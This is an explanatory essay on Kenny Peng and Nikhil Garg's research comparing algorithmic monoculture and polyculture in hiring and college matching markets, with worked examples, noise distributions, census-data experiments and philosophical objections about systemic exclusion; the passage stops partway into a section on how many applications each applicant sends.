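# Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg on monoculture in matching markets

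## The question and the model

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers evaluate people with the same algorithm. If competing employers all buy the same tool for scoring résumés, for example, an applicant gets the same score from each of them. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg of Cornell Tech study how this affects a whole market, where applicants compete for a limited number of places and firms compete for applicants who can each accept only one offer. They compare monoculture with polyculture, in which every firm makes its own separate evaluation. They find that firms hire weaker applicants under monoculture, provided that the errors in the evaluations are reasonably well behaved. Applicants who get a place under monoculture like it better on average, but some strong applicants run a greater risk of getting nothing. Sending out more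 applications improves an applicant's chances under polyculture but not under monoculture. The same number of people end up without a place either way, since the number of places is the same.

The word "monoculture" comes from farming. A region that plants a single crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease, while a region with several crops will usually lose only part of it. Computer security researchers borrowed the comparison long ago, and critics of automated hiring and lending took it up later. Applied to hiring, it suggests that a shared algorithm may be more accurate in normal times than the judgments it replaces, but will fail everywhere at once when conditions change. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against settling the matter by a quick analogy with agriculture. Their warning is reasonable, because the analogy is about shocks and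 doesn't show whether a shared algorithm does any harm when it is working as well as ever.

### Two firms and one shared ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can, using a model with only two firms. Each firm wants to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it, so each chooses between two imperfect rankings. One is a private ranking by the firm's own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of those at the other firm. The other comes from an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives the same list to every firm that uses it. Candidates accept any offer, and the firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its own.

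Suppose first that the algorithm is only as accurate as the human evaluators. Under many models of error, the firm that hires second would then rather have its own list than share the first firm's. If both lists have the same person on top, the second firm must take the second name on its list, and on average it does as well as it would have with a shared list. If the lists have different people on top, it gets the first name on an independent list instead of the runner-up on a shared one. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a hiring committee with two jobs to fill. The committee can hire the top two people from one meeting, or hire the top person, meet again the next day to rank everybody afresh, and hire the best person who remains. The second meeting is often worth the trouble.

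As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where the improvement exactly makes up for the lost independence, so a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm is indifferent between using it too and keeping its own evaluator. If one firm goes back to a human evaluator at this point, it does no worse. If the other firm then does the same, whichever firm hires second benefits, because a less accurate competitor more often leaves the best candidate behind. Two firms with human evaluators therefore hire better people in total than two firms with the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other firm does, yet together they still hire worse people than they would without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan liken this to Braess' paradox, in which a new road makes everybody's journey longer because each driver sensibly chooses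 to take it.

The loss is small in most of their numerical examples. With three candidates, values uniform around zero and Gaussian (bell-curve) errors, it is about 4% of the total value of the people hired. With three firms, four candidates and a different model of error, each firm gets about 0.551 instead of 0.552. Kleinberg and Raghavan can also construct cases where the total goes from positive to negative, if bad hires cost more than they produce. Some kinds of error remove or even reverse the effect. With errors from the Gumbel distribution, a standard choice in statistics, the second firm does equally well with a shared or an independent list, and with Laplacian errors and fifteen candidates it can do better by sharing.

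Kleinberg and Raghavan focus on two firms. They explore larger numbers mostly by computation and leave the general proofs open. Their candidates also have no preferences among employers, so the model can't be used to study whether people end up at employers they like, or what a firm does when the person it wants goes elsewhere. Peng and Garg add many firms and candidate preferences, but they leave out each firm's choice between the algorithm and its own evaluation. Instead, they impose monoculture or polyculture on all firms and compare the results.

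### Stable matching and cutoffs

When both sides of a market have preferences, it is not obvious what the outcome should be. The standard answer, stability, goes back to Gale and Shapley's *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962). An assignment of applicants to colleges is stable if no applicant and college would both prefer each other to what they got. Such a pair could abandon the assignment and match with each other.

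Stable assignments always exist, and deferred acceptance finds one. Each applicant first applies to their favourite college. Each college provisionally keeps its best applicants, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Those rejected apply to their next choice, where they may displace someone the college had been keeping. This continues until the rejections stop. Arnosti (2022), in *A Continuum Model of Stable Matching With Finite Capacities*, notes that variants of the procedure assign medical residencies in the United States and public school places in cities around the world. Most employers hire without such a clearing house, so for them stability is an assumption about where the market will settle.

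Stable matchings are awkward to analyse in a market with finitely many people, partly because there may be several of them. Azevedo and Leshno (2016), in *A Supply and Demand Framework for Two-Sided Matching Markets*, avoided this difficulty by keeping the number of colleges finite but treating students as a continuum, so numerous that no single one affects the total. Stable matchings then have a simple form. Each college has a cutoff, the lowest score at which it admits anyone, and each student goes to her favourite college among those whose cutoffs she clears. This is stable because a student missed the cutoff at any college she prefers to her own, and that college has filled its places with students who scored higher.

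Finding the stable matching therefore means finding the cutoffs at which the mass of students choosing each college equals its capacity. Azevedo and Leshno compare cutoffs to prices, since both bring demand into line with supply. In an example from the 2011 working version of their paper, there are two colleges, each the favourite of half the students, and each student's scores at the two are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. College 1 has room for a quarter of all students and college 2 for half, and their cutoffs are P1 and P2. The students who choose college 1 are those who prefer it and clear its cutoff, and those who prefer college 2 but clear only college 1's cutoff. Together they make up (1 + P2)(1 − P1)/2 of all students, which must equal 1/4. The same reasoning for college 2 gives (1 + P1)(1 − P2)/2 = 1/2. The only solution is P1 ≈ 0.640 and P2 ≈ 0.390.

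Real markets are finite. Azevedo and Leshno prove that as a finite market grows, the chance that its cutoffs differ from the continuum values by more than any given amount shrinks exponentially. Arnosti adds that the accuracy of the approximation depends on the number of seats at each school, so it should be more accurate for a university or a large employer than for a firm with one vacancy.

### Peng and Garg's market

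Peng and Garg adopt this framework and add errors to the scores. Their market has a continuum of applicants and m firms (or colleges; the mathematics is the same). Each applicant has a true value v, and all firms agree that a higher v is better. All firms have the same capacity, and together they have fewer places than there are applicants. Applicants' preferences are uniformly random, so every ranking of the firms is equally common and no firm is more popular than another. Everyone prefers any match to none.

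Firms cannot see v. Each sees an estimated value, which is the true value plus a random error, called noise. The two regimes differ only in how many errors there are for each applicant:

- In monoculture, there is a single error X, and every firm sees the same estimated value, v + X.
- In polyculture, there is a separate error for each firm, so the estimated values are v + X1, v + X2, ..., v + Xm. The errors are independent of one another and come from the same distribution as X.

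The market then settles into the matching that is stable under the estimated values, because firms have only these estimates to act on. Peng and Garg judge the result by the true values. Most earlier work on matching treats the stated preferences of schools and firms as their true preferences, which leaves no way to tell whether firms got the people they actually wanted.

The shared estimate in this model is no more accurate than the separate ones, which isolates the effect of sharing. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, by contrast, firms are drawn to the algorithm because it is more accurate. Peng and Garg remark in the 2023 preprint of the paper that many of their results hold without assuming equal accuracy.

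The first thing they prove is that all firms have the same cutoff. This sounds obvious, since nothing distinguishes one firm from another, but symmetry alone does not quite establish it. There might be a stable matching in which firm 1 is choosy and firm 2 is lax, along with a mirror image in which they trade places. To rule this out, Peng and Garg use a known property of stable matchings. Take all the sets of cutoffs that clear the market, and pick out for each firm the highest cutoff it has in any of them. These highest cutoffs, taken together, clear the market as well, and so do the lowest ones. By symmetry, the highest cutoff is the same number for every firm, and so is the lowest. If the highest were above the lowest, fewer applicants would find a place with the high cutoffs than with the low ones. But both must fill exactly the same number of places, so the two numbers are equal and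 there is only one cutoff. (The argument needs a technical assumption, that the distributions of true values and of noise have no gaps.)

With a common cutoff, it becomes easy to tell who gets a place. Under monoculture an applicant has one estimated value, and it clears the cutoff at every firm or at none. Under polyculture the applicant has m estimated values and needs only one of them to clear, so everything depends on the highest. Writing P_mono and P_poly for the two cutoffs, the chance that an applicant with true value v gets a place is:

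- Monoculture: Pr[v + X > P_mono]
- Polyculture: Pr[v + max(X1, ..., Xm) > P_poly]

Nearly everything else in the paper follows from these two lines. The highest of several draws tends to be larger than a single draw, so if the two cutoffs were equal, more people would find places under polyculture. Because the number of places is fixed, the cutoff must be lower under monoculture whenever there are at least two firms. A shared algorithm takes away an applicant's extra chances of a lucky score, but the lower cutoff compensates, so no more people are shut out in total.

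In the preprint, Peng and Garg suggest that the model best fits firms in the same industry, and also colleges, which tend to want similar students. They expect monoculture to look worse where firms want different things, because a shared score would give less weight to the strengths that make someone right for one particular firm. The model fixes the number of places, which is more natural for a college than for a company that would rather leave a job open than hire someone it doubts. Peng and Garg also assume that no employer is more popular than another because this makes the mathematics tractable, but it is plainly false of real labour markets. The complete independence of errors under polyculture is also a strong assumption, since two recruiters who read the same résumé will probably make some of the same mistakes.

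### A worked example

The following example uses Peng and Garg's formulas to calculate the two cutoffs for a market that they also use in their simulations. True values are uniform between 0 and 1, and noise is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. The noise is large enough that an applicant with a true value of 0.5 can receive any score from 0 to 1. The market has 25 firms with equal capacity, which together have places for half of the applicants, so each firm has room for 2% of all applicants.

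Under monoculture, the estimated values are spread symmetrically around 0.5, so half of them lie above that point and the cutoff is 0.50. Everyone above the cutoff can go to any of the 25 firms, and because preferences are random, each firm is the favourite of one in 25 of these people. That is 2% of all applicants, which equals the firm's capacity. The number of firms does not affect the cutoff.

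Under polyculture, a cutoff of 0.50 would be far too low. An applicant with true value v would miss the cutoff at any one firm with probability 1 − v, and at all 25 firms with probability (1 − v)^25. The average of (1 − v)^25 over all applicants is 1/26, so about 4% would get no offers. The other 96% would get at least one, but the firms have places for only 50%.

So the cutoff has to rise, and it is not hard to work out how far. Suppose it stands at some higher level P. Applicants with a true value below P − 0.5 cannot reach it even with the luckiest possible error, and they make up a share P − 0.5 of the population. Applicants above that line can reach it, but some of them miss at all 25 firms, and these add almost exactly another 1/26. The two groups together must come to one half:

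P − 0.5 + 1/26 = 0.5

This gives P = 1 − 1/26, or about 0.96. The same calculation gives a cutoff of about 0.67 for two firms, 0.83 for five and 0.91 for ten. With 25 firms, each firm has to make offers to between 14% and 15% of all applicants to fill its 2%, because about six in seven of them take an offer they like better elsewhere.

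## Why separate evaluations select stronger applicants

Any applicant's chances can be calculated from the cutoffs in the worked example, which are 0.50 under monoculture and about 0.96 under polyculture. An applicant with a true value of 0.6 is in the better half, so she would certainly get a place if firms could see true values. Under monoculture, she needs an error above −0.1. Every error between −0.5 and 0.5 is equally likely, so she gets a place with probability 0.60. Under polyculture, she needs an error above 0.36 from at least one of the 25 firms. Each firm turns her down with probability 0.86, but the probability that all 25 do is only about 0.02, so her chance of a place is about 0.98.

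Firms that could see true values would reject an applicant with a value of 0.4. He gets a place with probability 0.40 under monoculture but has no chance under polyculture, because even the largest possible error in his favor raises his score only to 0.9.

Firm welfare, the average true value of the people hired, is 0.667 under monoculture and about 0.749 under polyculture. The better half of the applicants have an average true value of 0.75, so the 25 firms do almost as well as they possibly could, even though each firm's own scores are poor. The same calculation for smaller numbers of firms, always with places for half of the applicants, gives:

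| Number of firms | Firm welfare, monoculture | Firm welfare, polyculture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.730 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.743 |
| 25 | 0.667 | 0.749 |

With two firms the gain is modest, as it was in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. Most of it comes from having more firms.

### Alice and Bob

Peng and Garg prove that this happens well beyond the example. In their first theorem, the number of firms grows while the total number of places stays the same. Under polyculture, the chance of a place then approaches 1 for every applicant who would get one if firms had perfect information, and 0 for everyone else, so firm welfare approaches the best possible. Under monoculture, adding firms changes nothing, because they all share the same error in evaluating an applicant.

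The theorem requires max-concentrating noise, which means that the largest of an applicant's n errors becomes predictable as n grows. More precisely, for any fixed margin, the probability that the largest of n randomly drawn errors differs from its expected value by more than that margin goes to zero. Uniform noise meets this condition, as does, roughly, any noise whose upper tail thins out faster than that of an exponential distribution. In the worked example, the largest of 25 errors has an expected value of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.04, compared with a standard deviation of 0.29 for a single error. Gaussian noise also meets the condition, but its largest error concentrates slowly. With 25 errors, the largest still varies about half as much as a single one.

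To see why this is enough, suppose Alice has a higher true value than Bob, but Bob gets a place and Alice doesn't. All firms have the same cutoff, so Bob's highest score must be above it and Alice's below it. An applicant's highest score is their true value plus their luckiest error, so Bob's luckiest error must exceed Alice's by more than the gap between their true values. With many firms, both luckiest errors will be close to the same predictable number, and the chance that they differ by that much approaches zero. So Bob almost never gets a place when Alice doesn't. The same is true of any other pair with different true values, and the firms fill all their places, so the people they hire must be almost exactly the applicants with the highest true values.

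If Alice's true value is 0.6, Bob's is 0.4, and the noise is the same as in the worked example, Bob scores higher than Alice 32% of the time under monoculture. When each of them has 25 scores, his best score is higher than hers about once in 600 tries.

Firms share no information in this process. Each one only adjusts its cutoff until its places are full, and this is enough to select the stronger applicants. The high cutoff allows for the winner's curse, which is a firm's tendency to make offers to people it has overestimated. In the example, everyone who gets an offer under polyculture has a score above 0.96 from that firm, yet the average hire is worth only 0.75. Subtracting the expected luckiest error, 0.46, from the cutoff, 0.96, gives 0.50, the true value that separates the better half of the applicants from the rest. Peng and Garg prove that the cutoff settles in this way whenever the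 noise is max-concentrating and there are enough firms.

The separate evaluations can also be less accurate than the shared one and still select stronger applicants. If the separate errors in the example ranged from −1 to 1, twice the range of the shared algorithm's errors, 25 firms would achieve firm welfare of about 0.74, compared with 0.667 under monoculture. Even noisier evaluations would require more firms to get the same benefit.

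### The best score and the average score

Peng and Garg compare the market to giving students a series of tests, each a noisy measure of ability. The obvious way to find the most able students is to average each student's results, which works for any noise with a finite mean because good and bad luck cancel out over enough tests. A market with separate evaluations can also judge people well, but it does something closer to looking only at each student's best, and so luckiest, result, because one good score is enough for a job. Garg (2026) calls the extra evaluations "more lottery tickets" in a set of lecture slides, *Recommendations in High-Stake Settings*.

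If every applicant gets the same number of evaluations and the largest error in each applicant's favor is about the same, luck adds roughly a constant to everyone's best score and the ranking is correct. For uniform noise, the best score is a better guide than the average, because the largest of 25 errors has a standard deviation of about 0.04, while their average has one of about 0.06. But the accuracy of the best score depends entirely on how the extreme errors behave, a dependence that averaging avoids.

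### Noise that reverses the result

Peng and Garg study this dependence in a follow-up paper, *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (2024). They show that with long-tailed noise, firms under polyculture hire almost at random. As the number of firms grows, every applicant's chance of a place approaches the total number of places divided by the number of applicants, whatever the applicant's true value.

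Noise X is long-tailed if, for every fixed amount d > 0,

Pr[X > x + d | X > x] → 1 as x → ∞.

If an error is known to be above some very high level, it is almost certainly also above that level plus a fixed amount d. The Pareto distribution, which economists often use to model large fortunes, has this property. For example, someone known to have over a billion dollars very probably has over a billion and one thousand dollars.

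Alice and Bob show why this ruins the selection. Write vA and vB for their true values, with d = vA − vB, and consider a firm with cutoff P. Alice clears the cutoff if her error is above P − vA. Bob needs an error above P − vB, which is larger by d. The ratio of his chance to hers is

Pr[X > (P − vA) + d] / Pr[X > P − vA],

and this is the conditional probability in the definition, with x = P − vA. As the cutoff rises, the ratio goes to 1, so Bob becomes as likely as Alice to get an offer. And the cutoffs have to rise as firms are added, at all but a few firms, because otherwise too many people would have a lucky score somewhere. Once the cutoffs are high enough, practically the only way to clear one is to have a freak error, and freak errors come to strong and weak applicants alike. (The full proof needs more care, since it has to compare their chances of clearing at least one of many cutoffs.)

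The result reverses if the noise in the worked example follows a Pareto distribution with shape 2 and scale 0.3, which Peng and Garg use in one of their simulations. Under monoculture, Alice (0.6) now gets a place with probability 0.53 and Bob (0.4) with probability 0.24. Under polyculture with 25 firms, her chance is still 0.53 but his rises to 0.45. The shared algorithm is therefore much better at selecting applicants in this case. Firm welfare is about 0.70 under monoculture and 0.56 under polyculture, which is not far above the 0.50 that firms would get by choosing at random.

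Exponential noise lies between the two cases. If an exponential error is above x, the chance that it is also above x + d is the same for every x, so raising the cutoff makes it no easier or harder to tell Alice from Bob. In a simulation with 2,000 students and 1,000 places, Peng and Garg found that adding colleges made each student's chance of a place nearly all-or-nothing with uniform noise, made students' chances more equal with Pareto noise, and hardly changed them with exponential noise. The Gumbel distribution, which made the effect disappear in Kleinberg and Raghavan's two-firm model, is also an intermediate case, and exactly what happens in these intermediate cases is an open question.

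The follow-up paper also does without two of the original model's less realistic assumptions. Applicants can have any preferences at all, so they may all want the same few firms, and firms can differ in size as long as none has an outsized share of the places. Their cutoffs will then differ, which makes the proof considerably harder. Peng and Garg get around this without calculating the cutoffs. They rely on the fact that an applicant's preferences decide where she goes, while her chance of getting any place depends only on whether she clears at least one cutoff. (For this more general theorem they define max-concentrating noise more strictly: the variance of the largest of n errors must shrink at least as fast as some power of n. They list Gaussian noise as an example, but its variance shrinks only like 1/log n, so the Gaussian case seems to be covered only by the original theorem.)

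In an extension, the result also holds when a large group of firms agree on who is good and firms outside the group look for something else. Peng and Garg simulate a market with two such groups, in which every student prefers any college in the first group to any in the second. With 20 colleges in each group and uniform noise, students end up almost exactly where they would if colleges made no errors, but with Pareto noise the assignment looks random.

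Neither paper measures which kind of noise real evaluations have. To tell which kind a hiring process has, we would need to know whether an extraordinary score is much better evidence of ability than a merely good one, or more often the result of a scoring error. Putting scores on a scale from 0 to 100 wouldn't rule out long tails, because firms in the model act only on the order of the applicants, and rescaling the scores doesn't change that order.

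### A test with census data

Peng and Garg also replaced the artificial noise with the mistakes of real prediction models. They used ACSIncome, a dataset of US census survey responses, where the task is to predict from ten features whether a person earns more than $50,000. A person's true value is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. For each of the 45 possible pairs of features, Peng and Garg trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that estimates a probability. They kept the 20 most accurate models and drew 50 random sets of five, each containing models with accuracies within 0.05 of one another.

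Peng and Garg then tested each set of models in a market with five firms of 1,000 places each. In the polyculture market, each firm used a different model from the set. In each of the five monoculture markets, all firms used the same model. The 13,593 applicants came from the Texas data for 2018, and 5,055 of them had a true value of 1. In 47 of the 50 sets, firms in the polyculture market hired more of these 5,055 applicants than firms in any of the five monoculture markets.

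The California data gave a weaker result. Of the 19,567 applicants, 7,933 had a true value of 1, and polyculture beat all five monocultures in only 19 of the 50 sets, though it beat their average in 44. Peng and Garg's theorem requires the noise to be strictly max-concentrating, and they suggest that the noise in California may not be. This is possible, but they don't test it. The experiment also departs from the theorem by using only five firms and by training the models on the same people, which will lead them to share some mistakes.

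Beating all five monocultures is also a harder test than the theorem requires, since it doesn't guarantee that a few firms with models of unequal quality will do better than if they all used the best one. Comparing polyculture with the average monoculture is closer to the theory, because the average measures how well firms would do with a typical shared model. Polyculture did well in that comparison in both states.

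Peng and Garg call income prediction a toy task and say it isn't a legitimate way to judge anyone's employability. The experiment shows that the advantage of separate evaluations can persist when the errors come from trained models, but we can't infer from it how large that advantage would be in hiring. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues later tested the same prediction with language models whose errors are correlated.

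### One algorithm that pools the scores

In all these comparisons, polyculture has more information than monoculture. In the worked example, it has 25 estimates of each applicant, while monoculture has one. Hedden and Raghavan object that monoculture need not have less information. A single algorithm could combine all the separate scores into one score for every firm to use. If it gave each applicant the highest of her scores, then by Peng and Garg's theorem, firms using it would also hire only the best applicants as the number of scores grew. In principle, a single algorithm could always do at least as well as polyculture, since it could work out whom the separate firms would have hired and select the same people.

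It could often do better, because the highest score is rarely the best summary of many scores. For Gaussian noise the best summary is the average. To check this, Hedden and Raghavan simulated a market with 1,000 candidates, whose true values came from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The errors were Gaussian too, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each firm had ten jobs, candidates had random preferences, and deferred acceptance produced the stable matching. The simulation compared three systems:

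- ordinary monoculture, with one shared score per candidate
- polyculture, with a separate score at each firm
- pooled monoculture, in which all firms share the average of the polyculture scores.

Hedden and Raghavan rated each system on a scale from 0 (the worst possible hires) to 1 (the best) and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The pooled algorithm came first for every number of firms they tried. Polyculture was close behind, and ordinary monoculture was somewhat further back. The order was the same when firms took turns hiring one person each. Polyculture does slightly worse than the pooled algorithm because each firm decides using only its own score, while the pooled algorithm uses all the scores for every decision.

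The best way to pool scores depends on the noise. In the worked example, where errors are uniform, a pooled algorithm that averaged the 25 scores would achieve firm welfare of about 0.747, slightly less than polyculture's 0.749, while one that used the highest score would match polyculture exactly. Pooling helps much more when the noise is long-tailed. A pooled algorithm could then use each applicant's median score, which a few extreme errors barely affect, and so distinguish Alice from Bob, which the separate firms mostly fail to do.

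I think the objection refutes the idea that sharing an algorithm must make hiring less accurate. Ordinary monoculture does worse in Peng and Garg's model because each applicant is evaluated only once, but a shared algorithm could in theory include as many evaluations as we like.

Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that developers might not build such an algorithm. Collecting and cleaning data and building models all cost money. If one firm's algorithm uses a personality test and another's searches social media, a central developer might decide that using both adds too little to justify the expense. Pooling human judgments would be harder still, because the developer would have to ask hiring managers at every firm for their opinions of the candidates, and avoiding that work may have been the reason for building an algorithm.

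## What a shared evaluation does to applicants

In the worked example, firms hire stronger people under polyculture, but only 29% of those hired get their favourite firm. On average, they rank the firm that hires them between fourth and fifth out of 25. Under monoculture, everyone who is hired gets their favourite firm.

The difference arises because, under monoculture, an applicant whose shared score clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all 25, so she picks the firm she likes best. Under polyculture, she may miss the cutoff at her eight favourite firms and clear it at her ninth choice.

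Peng and Garg's second theorem makes this precise. It has three parts, and one has just come up: under monoculture, everyone who gets a place gets their top choice. Another is that every applicant is at least as likely to get her top choice under monoculture as under polyculture. To get it, she needs the estimated value at one particular firm to clear the cutoff. In both regimes that estimate is her true value plus a single error, so all that matters is the height of the cutoff, which is lower under monoculture. (This comparison assumes that the shared evaluation is as accurate as the separate ones. If separate evaluations had no errors at all, as Peng and Garg point out in the preprint, the top applicants would all get their first choice under polyculture, while a noisy shared algorithm would leave some of them with nothing.)

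The remaining part of the result shows that monoculture hurts strong applicants. If the noise is max-concentrating and there are enough firms, applicants who would get a place under perfect information are almost certain to get one under polyculture, but under monoculture one bad score can leave them without a place. The only exceptions are applicants so good that even the worst possible error leaves them above the cutoff, and in the worked example almost no one is that good.

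| True value | Top choice, monoculture | Top choice, polyculture | No place, monoculture | No place, polyculture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.10 | almost 0 |

Under monoculture, an applicant with a true value of 0.9 has a 90% chance of getting her favourite firm and a 10% chance of getting no firm. Under polyculture, the chance that all 25 firms reject her is less than one in a million. But she has only a 44% chance of an offer from her favourite firm, and an 18% chance of ending up at her fourth choice or lower.

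Which system she should prefer depends on how much she values a place at a firm other than her favourite. Suppose her favourite firm is worth 1 to her, having no place is worth 0, and every other firm is worth s, somewhere in between. Monoculture is then worth 0.90 to her and polyculture 0.44 + 0.56s, so she prefers polyculture if s is above about 0.82. Someone who can't afford to be out of work will probably put s close to 1, while someone with savings who badly wants one particular job may put it much lower. For an applicant with a true value of 0.6, the break-even point is only about 0.55, because she is much more likely to get nothing under monoculture. An applicant with a true value of 0.4 prefers monoculture whatever the value of s, since it gives him his only chance of a place.

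An applicant who doesn't know her true value would choose monoculture. Her chance of getting a place is one half with or without monoculture, but under monoculture any place she gets is her first choice.

### School lotteries

Researchers had already found something similar in school admissions. When a school has more applicants than places and no reason to prefer one child over another, it often admits children by lottery. A city can draw one number for each child and use it at every school, or draw a separate number for each child at each school. More children get their first choice with a single number, a finding that Peng and Garg describe as well established, even though separate numbers give a child who is unlucky at one school a fresh chance at the next.

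Separate lottery numbers for each school can leave two children each with the place the other wants. Suppose Ana prefers school A but loses the draw there and wins at school B, while Ben prefers B but loses there and wins at A. This can't happen if each child has a single number for all schools, because Ben's number would have to be better than Ana's for him to get A and worse than hers for her to get B. Polyculture creates the same mismatches among employees for no good reason, since firms in the model disagree about applicants only because of errors.

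An algorithm's error can put a weaker applicant ahead of a stronger one, but a school lottery can't make that mistake because the children in it are interchangeable. This difference helps explain why research on school choice mostly finds it useful for schools to rank children the same way, while research on monoculture mostly finds harm.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that successful applicants may also be able to bargain for higher pay if they have an offer from every firm. They are unsure how much this would help people who are out of work, because most recent research on competing offers concerns people who already have a job. Peng and Garg's model has no wages, so it can't help settle the question.

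### When applicants want the same firms

If all applicants have the same top choice and that firm has room for 5% of them, at most 5% can get their top choice, however firms evaluate them. The result that everyone with a place gets their favourite firm therefore depends on the assumption that preferences are random.

To see which results still hold without it, Peng and Garg simulated markets with 1,000 applicants and ten firms, each with 50 places. True values were uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise was Gaussian. An applicant's preference for a firm depended on the firm's general quality, its closeness to the applicant, and personal taste. They varied the weights on quality and closeness from 0 to 20 and averaged the results over 100 random markets.

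As the weight on general quality rose, fewer applicants got their top choice under both monoculture and polyculture. But at every weight, applicants were still more likely to get their top choice under monoculture, and those who got a place liked it better on average. Some applicants were still less likely to get any place under monoculture, and firms still hired stronger applicants under polyculture.

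The advantage for applicants would disappear, though, if all 1,000 of them ranked the ten firms identically. Under any system of evaluation, 50 would get their first choice, 50 their second, and so on down to the tenth, for an average of 5.5. Monoculture can improve the average only to the extent that applicants want different things.

In the experiment with census data, where preferences were random, applicants who got places ranked their places higher on average under monoculture. This was true for all 50 sets of models, in both Texas and California. Under monoculture, nearly all of these applicants got their top choice.

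### The dispute over systemic exclusion

Critics of monoculture have worried more about people who get nothing. Peng and Garg respond in particular to the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer is not generally a moral problem, but that exclusion from a whole sector needs a justification. A quirk in one firm's algorithm may lead it to reject a qualified person, but other firms, whose algorithms have different quirks, may still hire that person. If all the firms use the same algorithm, the same quirk can shut the person out everywhere. In a talk at MIT's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), Creel asked whether such exclusion is unfair even when it has nothing to do with bias against a group.

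Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure the problem. They count a systemic failure whenever every decision-maker fails the same person, for example by rejecting her application. Some of these failures would happen by chance, so they divide the observed rate by the rate they would expect if the firms' decisions were unrelated:

homogenization = Pr[all k firms reject the same person] / (product of the k firms' rejection rates)

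If three firms each reject half of their applicants independently, one applicant in eight will be rejected by all three. If the firms share an algorithm, half of the applicants will be, which is four times as many. Bommasani and colleagues use this ratio to measure homogenization, and in tests on three datasets they found that sharing training data reliably increased it.

This measure takes each firm's rejections as given. Peng and Garg reply that firms have a fixed number of places to fill, so monoculture can change who goes without a place but not how many people do.

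In the worked example, half of all applicants get no offer under either monoculture or polyculture, but the homogenization measure is far higher under monoculture. Under polyculture it is about 25, which exceeds 1 because separate firms still tend to reject the same weak applicants. Under monoculture it is about 17 million, because each firm makes offers to half of the applicants and 25 independent rejections in a row would be extremely rare.

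Monoculture does change which applicants go without a place. A quarter of the stronger half of applicants get no place under monoculture, compared with about 3% under polyculture. Creel and Hellman's concern about qualified people is therefore justified within the model, but monoculture also lets in a weaker applicant for every strong one it shuts out.

Hedden and Raghavan defend Peng and Garg's reply, arguing that rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all, even under monoculture, because the runner-up at one firm may be the best candidate left for the next. They suspect that people who think otherwise are imagining firms that hire anyone above a fixed score. In that case, more people would find work under polyculture, but only because there would be more jobs. Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to expect more jobs under polyculture without evidence, though they allow that some searches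 might fail under monoculture because firms are all chasing the same candidates.

### Excluded groups and repeated exclusion

Monoculture could still be worse if the people without jobs all came from one social group. Hedden and Raghavan imagine 100 candidates and 90 firms with one job each. Under monoculture, a group of ten all miss out if the shared algorithm ranks them in the bottom ten places. Under polyculture, they can all miss out even if not all 90 algorithms rank them there, because a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second still misses out if each firm has a different favourite. With three candidates, two jobs and completely random rankings, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out under either regime.

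Whether monoculture or polyculture is riskier for groups depends on what we know about the algorithms. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, monoculture will certainly exclude one group completely, while polyculture may not. If no algorithm does this, monoculture certainly won't exclude a whole group, but polyculture still could by accident. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture doesn't clearly increase the risk.

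Their analysis is about an extreme event. With random rankings, the chance that a particular group of ten all miss out is about one in 17 trillion. A more realistic worry is that an algorithm marks a group down somewhat, so that firms hire fewer of its members. Under monoculture, people in that group could not turn to a firm that was unbiased or biased in a different way. Peng and Garg say in the preprint that their results do not address the possibility that monoculture spreads racial or socioeconomic biases. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when all firms use one ranking.

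Peng and Garg doubt that monoculture would leave the same people jobless year after year, because a decent algorithm would take account of new qualifications and recent performance. Polyculture can exclude people just as persistently. In the worked example, nobody with a true value below about 0.46 can get a place under polyculture, however many years they try. Under monoculture they have a chance each year if the algorithm's errors change. If the errors stay the same, monoculture permanently excludes some strong applicants instead.

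### Being considered by a human

The argument about fixed places concerns who gets a job. Creel, in an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, focuses on an earlier stage, when an algorithm decides which applications a human recruiter will read. For Creel, an applicant has had a chance only if her score guarantees that a human will consider her. People whom a shared algorithm screens out everywhere could reasonably object to the system if such exclusion could be reduced without much sacrifice. Creel suggests that individual firms add some randomness to their screening.

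Hedden and Raghavan answer that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. They accept that getting past the algorithm can give an applicant confidence or interview practice, and that human consideration might even be good in itself. They call Creel "officially neutral" on that last question. But they think human consideration is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, especially if she never learns that anyone read her application.

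That may be right, but Peng and Garg's reply doesn't answer this version of the objection, because the number of people a human considers is not fixed. Suppose each of the 25 firms in the worked example passed every applicant with a score above 0.50 to a recruiter. Under polyculture, 96% of applicants would reach a recruiter at at least one firm, compared with only 50% under monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) measured rejections by real algorithms at this screening stage.

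Peng and Garg acknowledge that they judge outcomes by quantitative measures of welfare and leave out arguments based on rights or claims. If every applicant has a right to a human reader, or if the best applicants have a claim to the available jobs, a better average match for other people may not make up for violating that right or claim.

### Sending more applications

Up to this point, every applicant has applied to every firm. In their third theorem, Peng and Garg let each applicant apply to her k favourite firms, where k varies randomly between applicants and is unrelated to their true values. Because all firms have the same cutoff, she would gain nothing by replacing a favourite with a firm she likes less.

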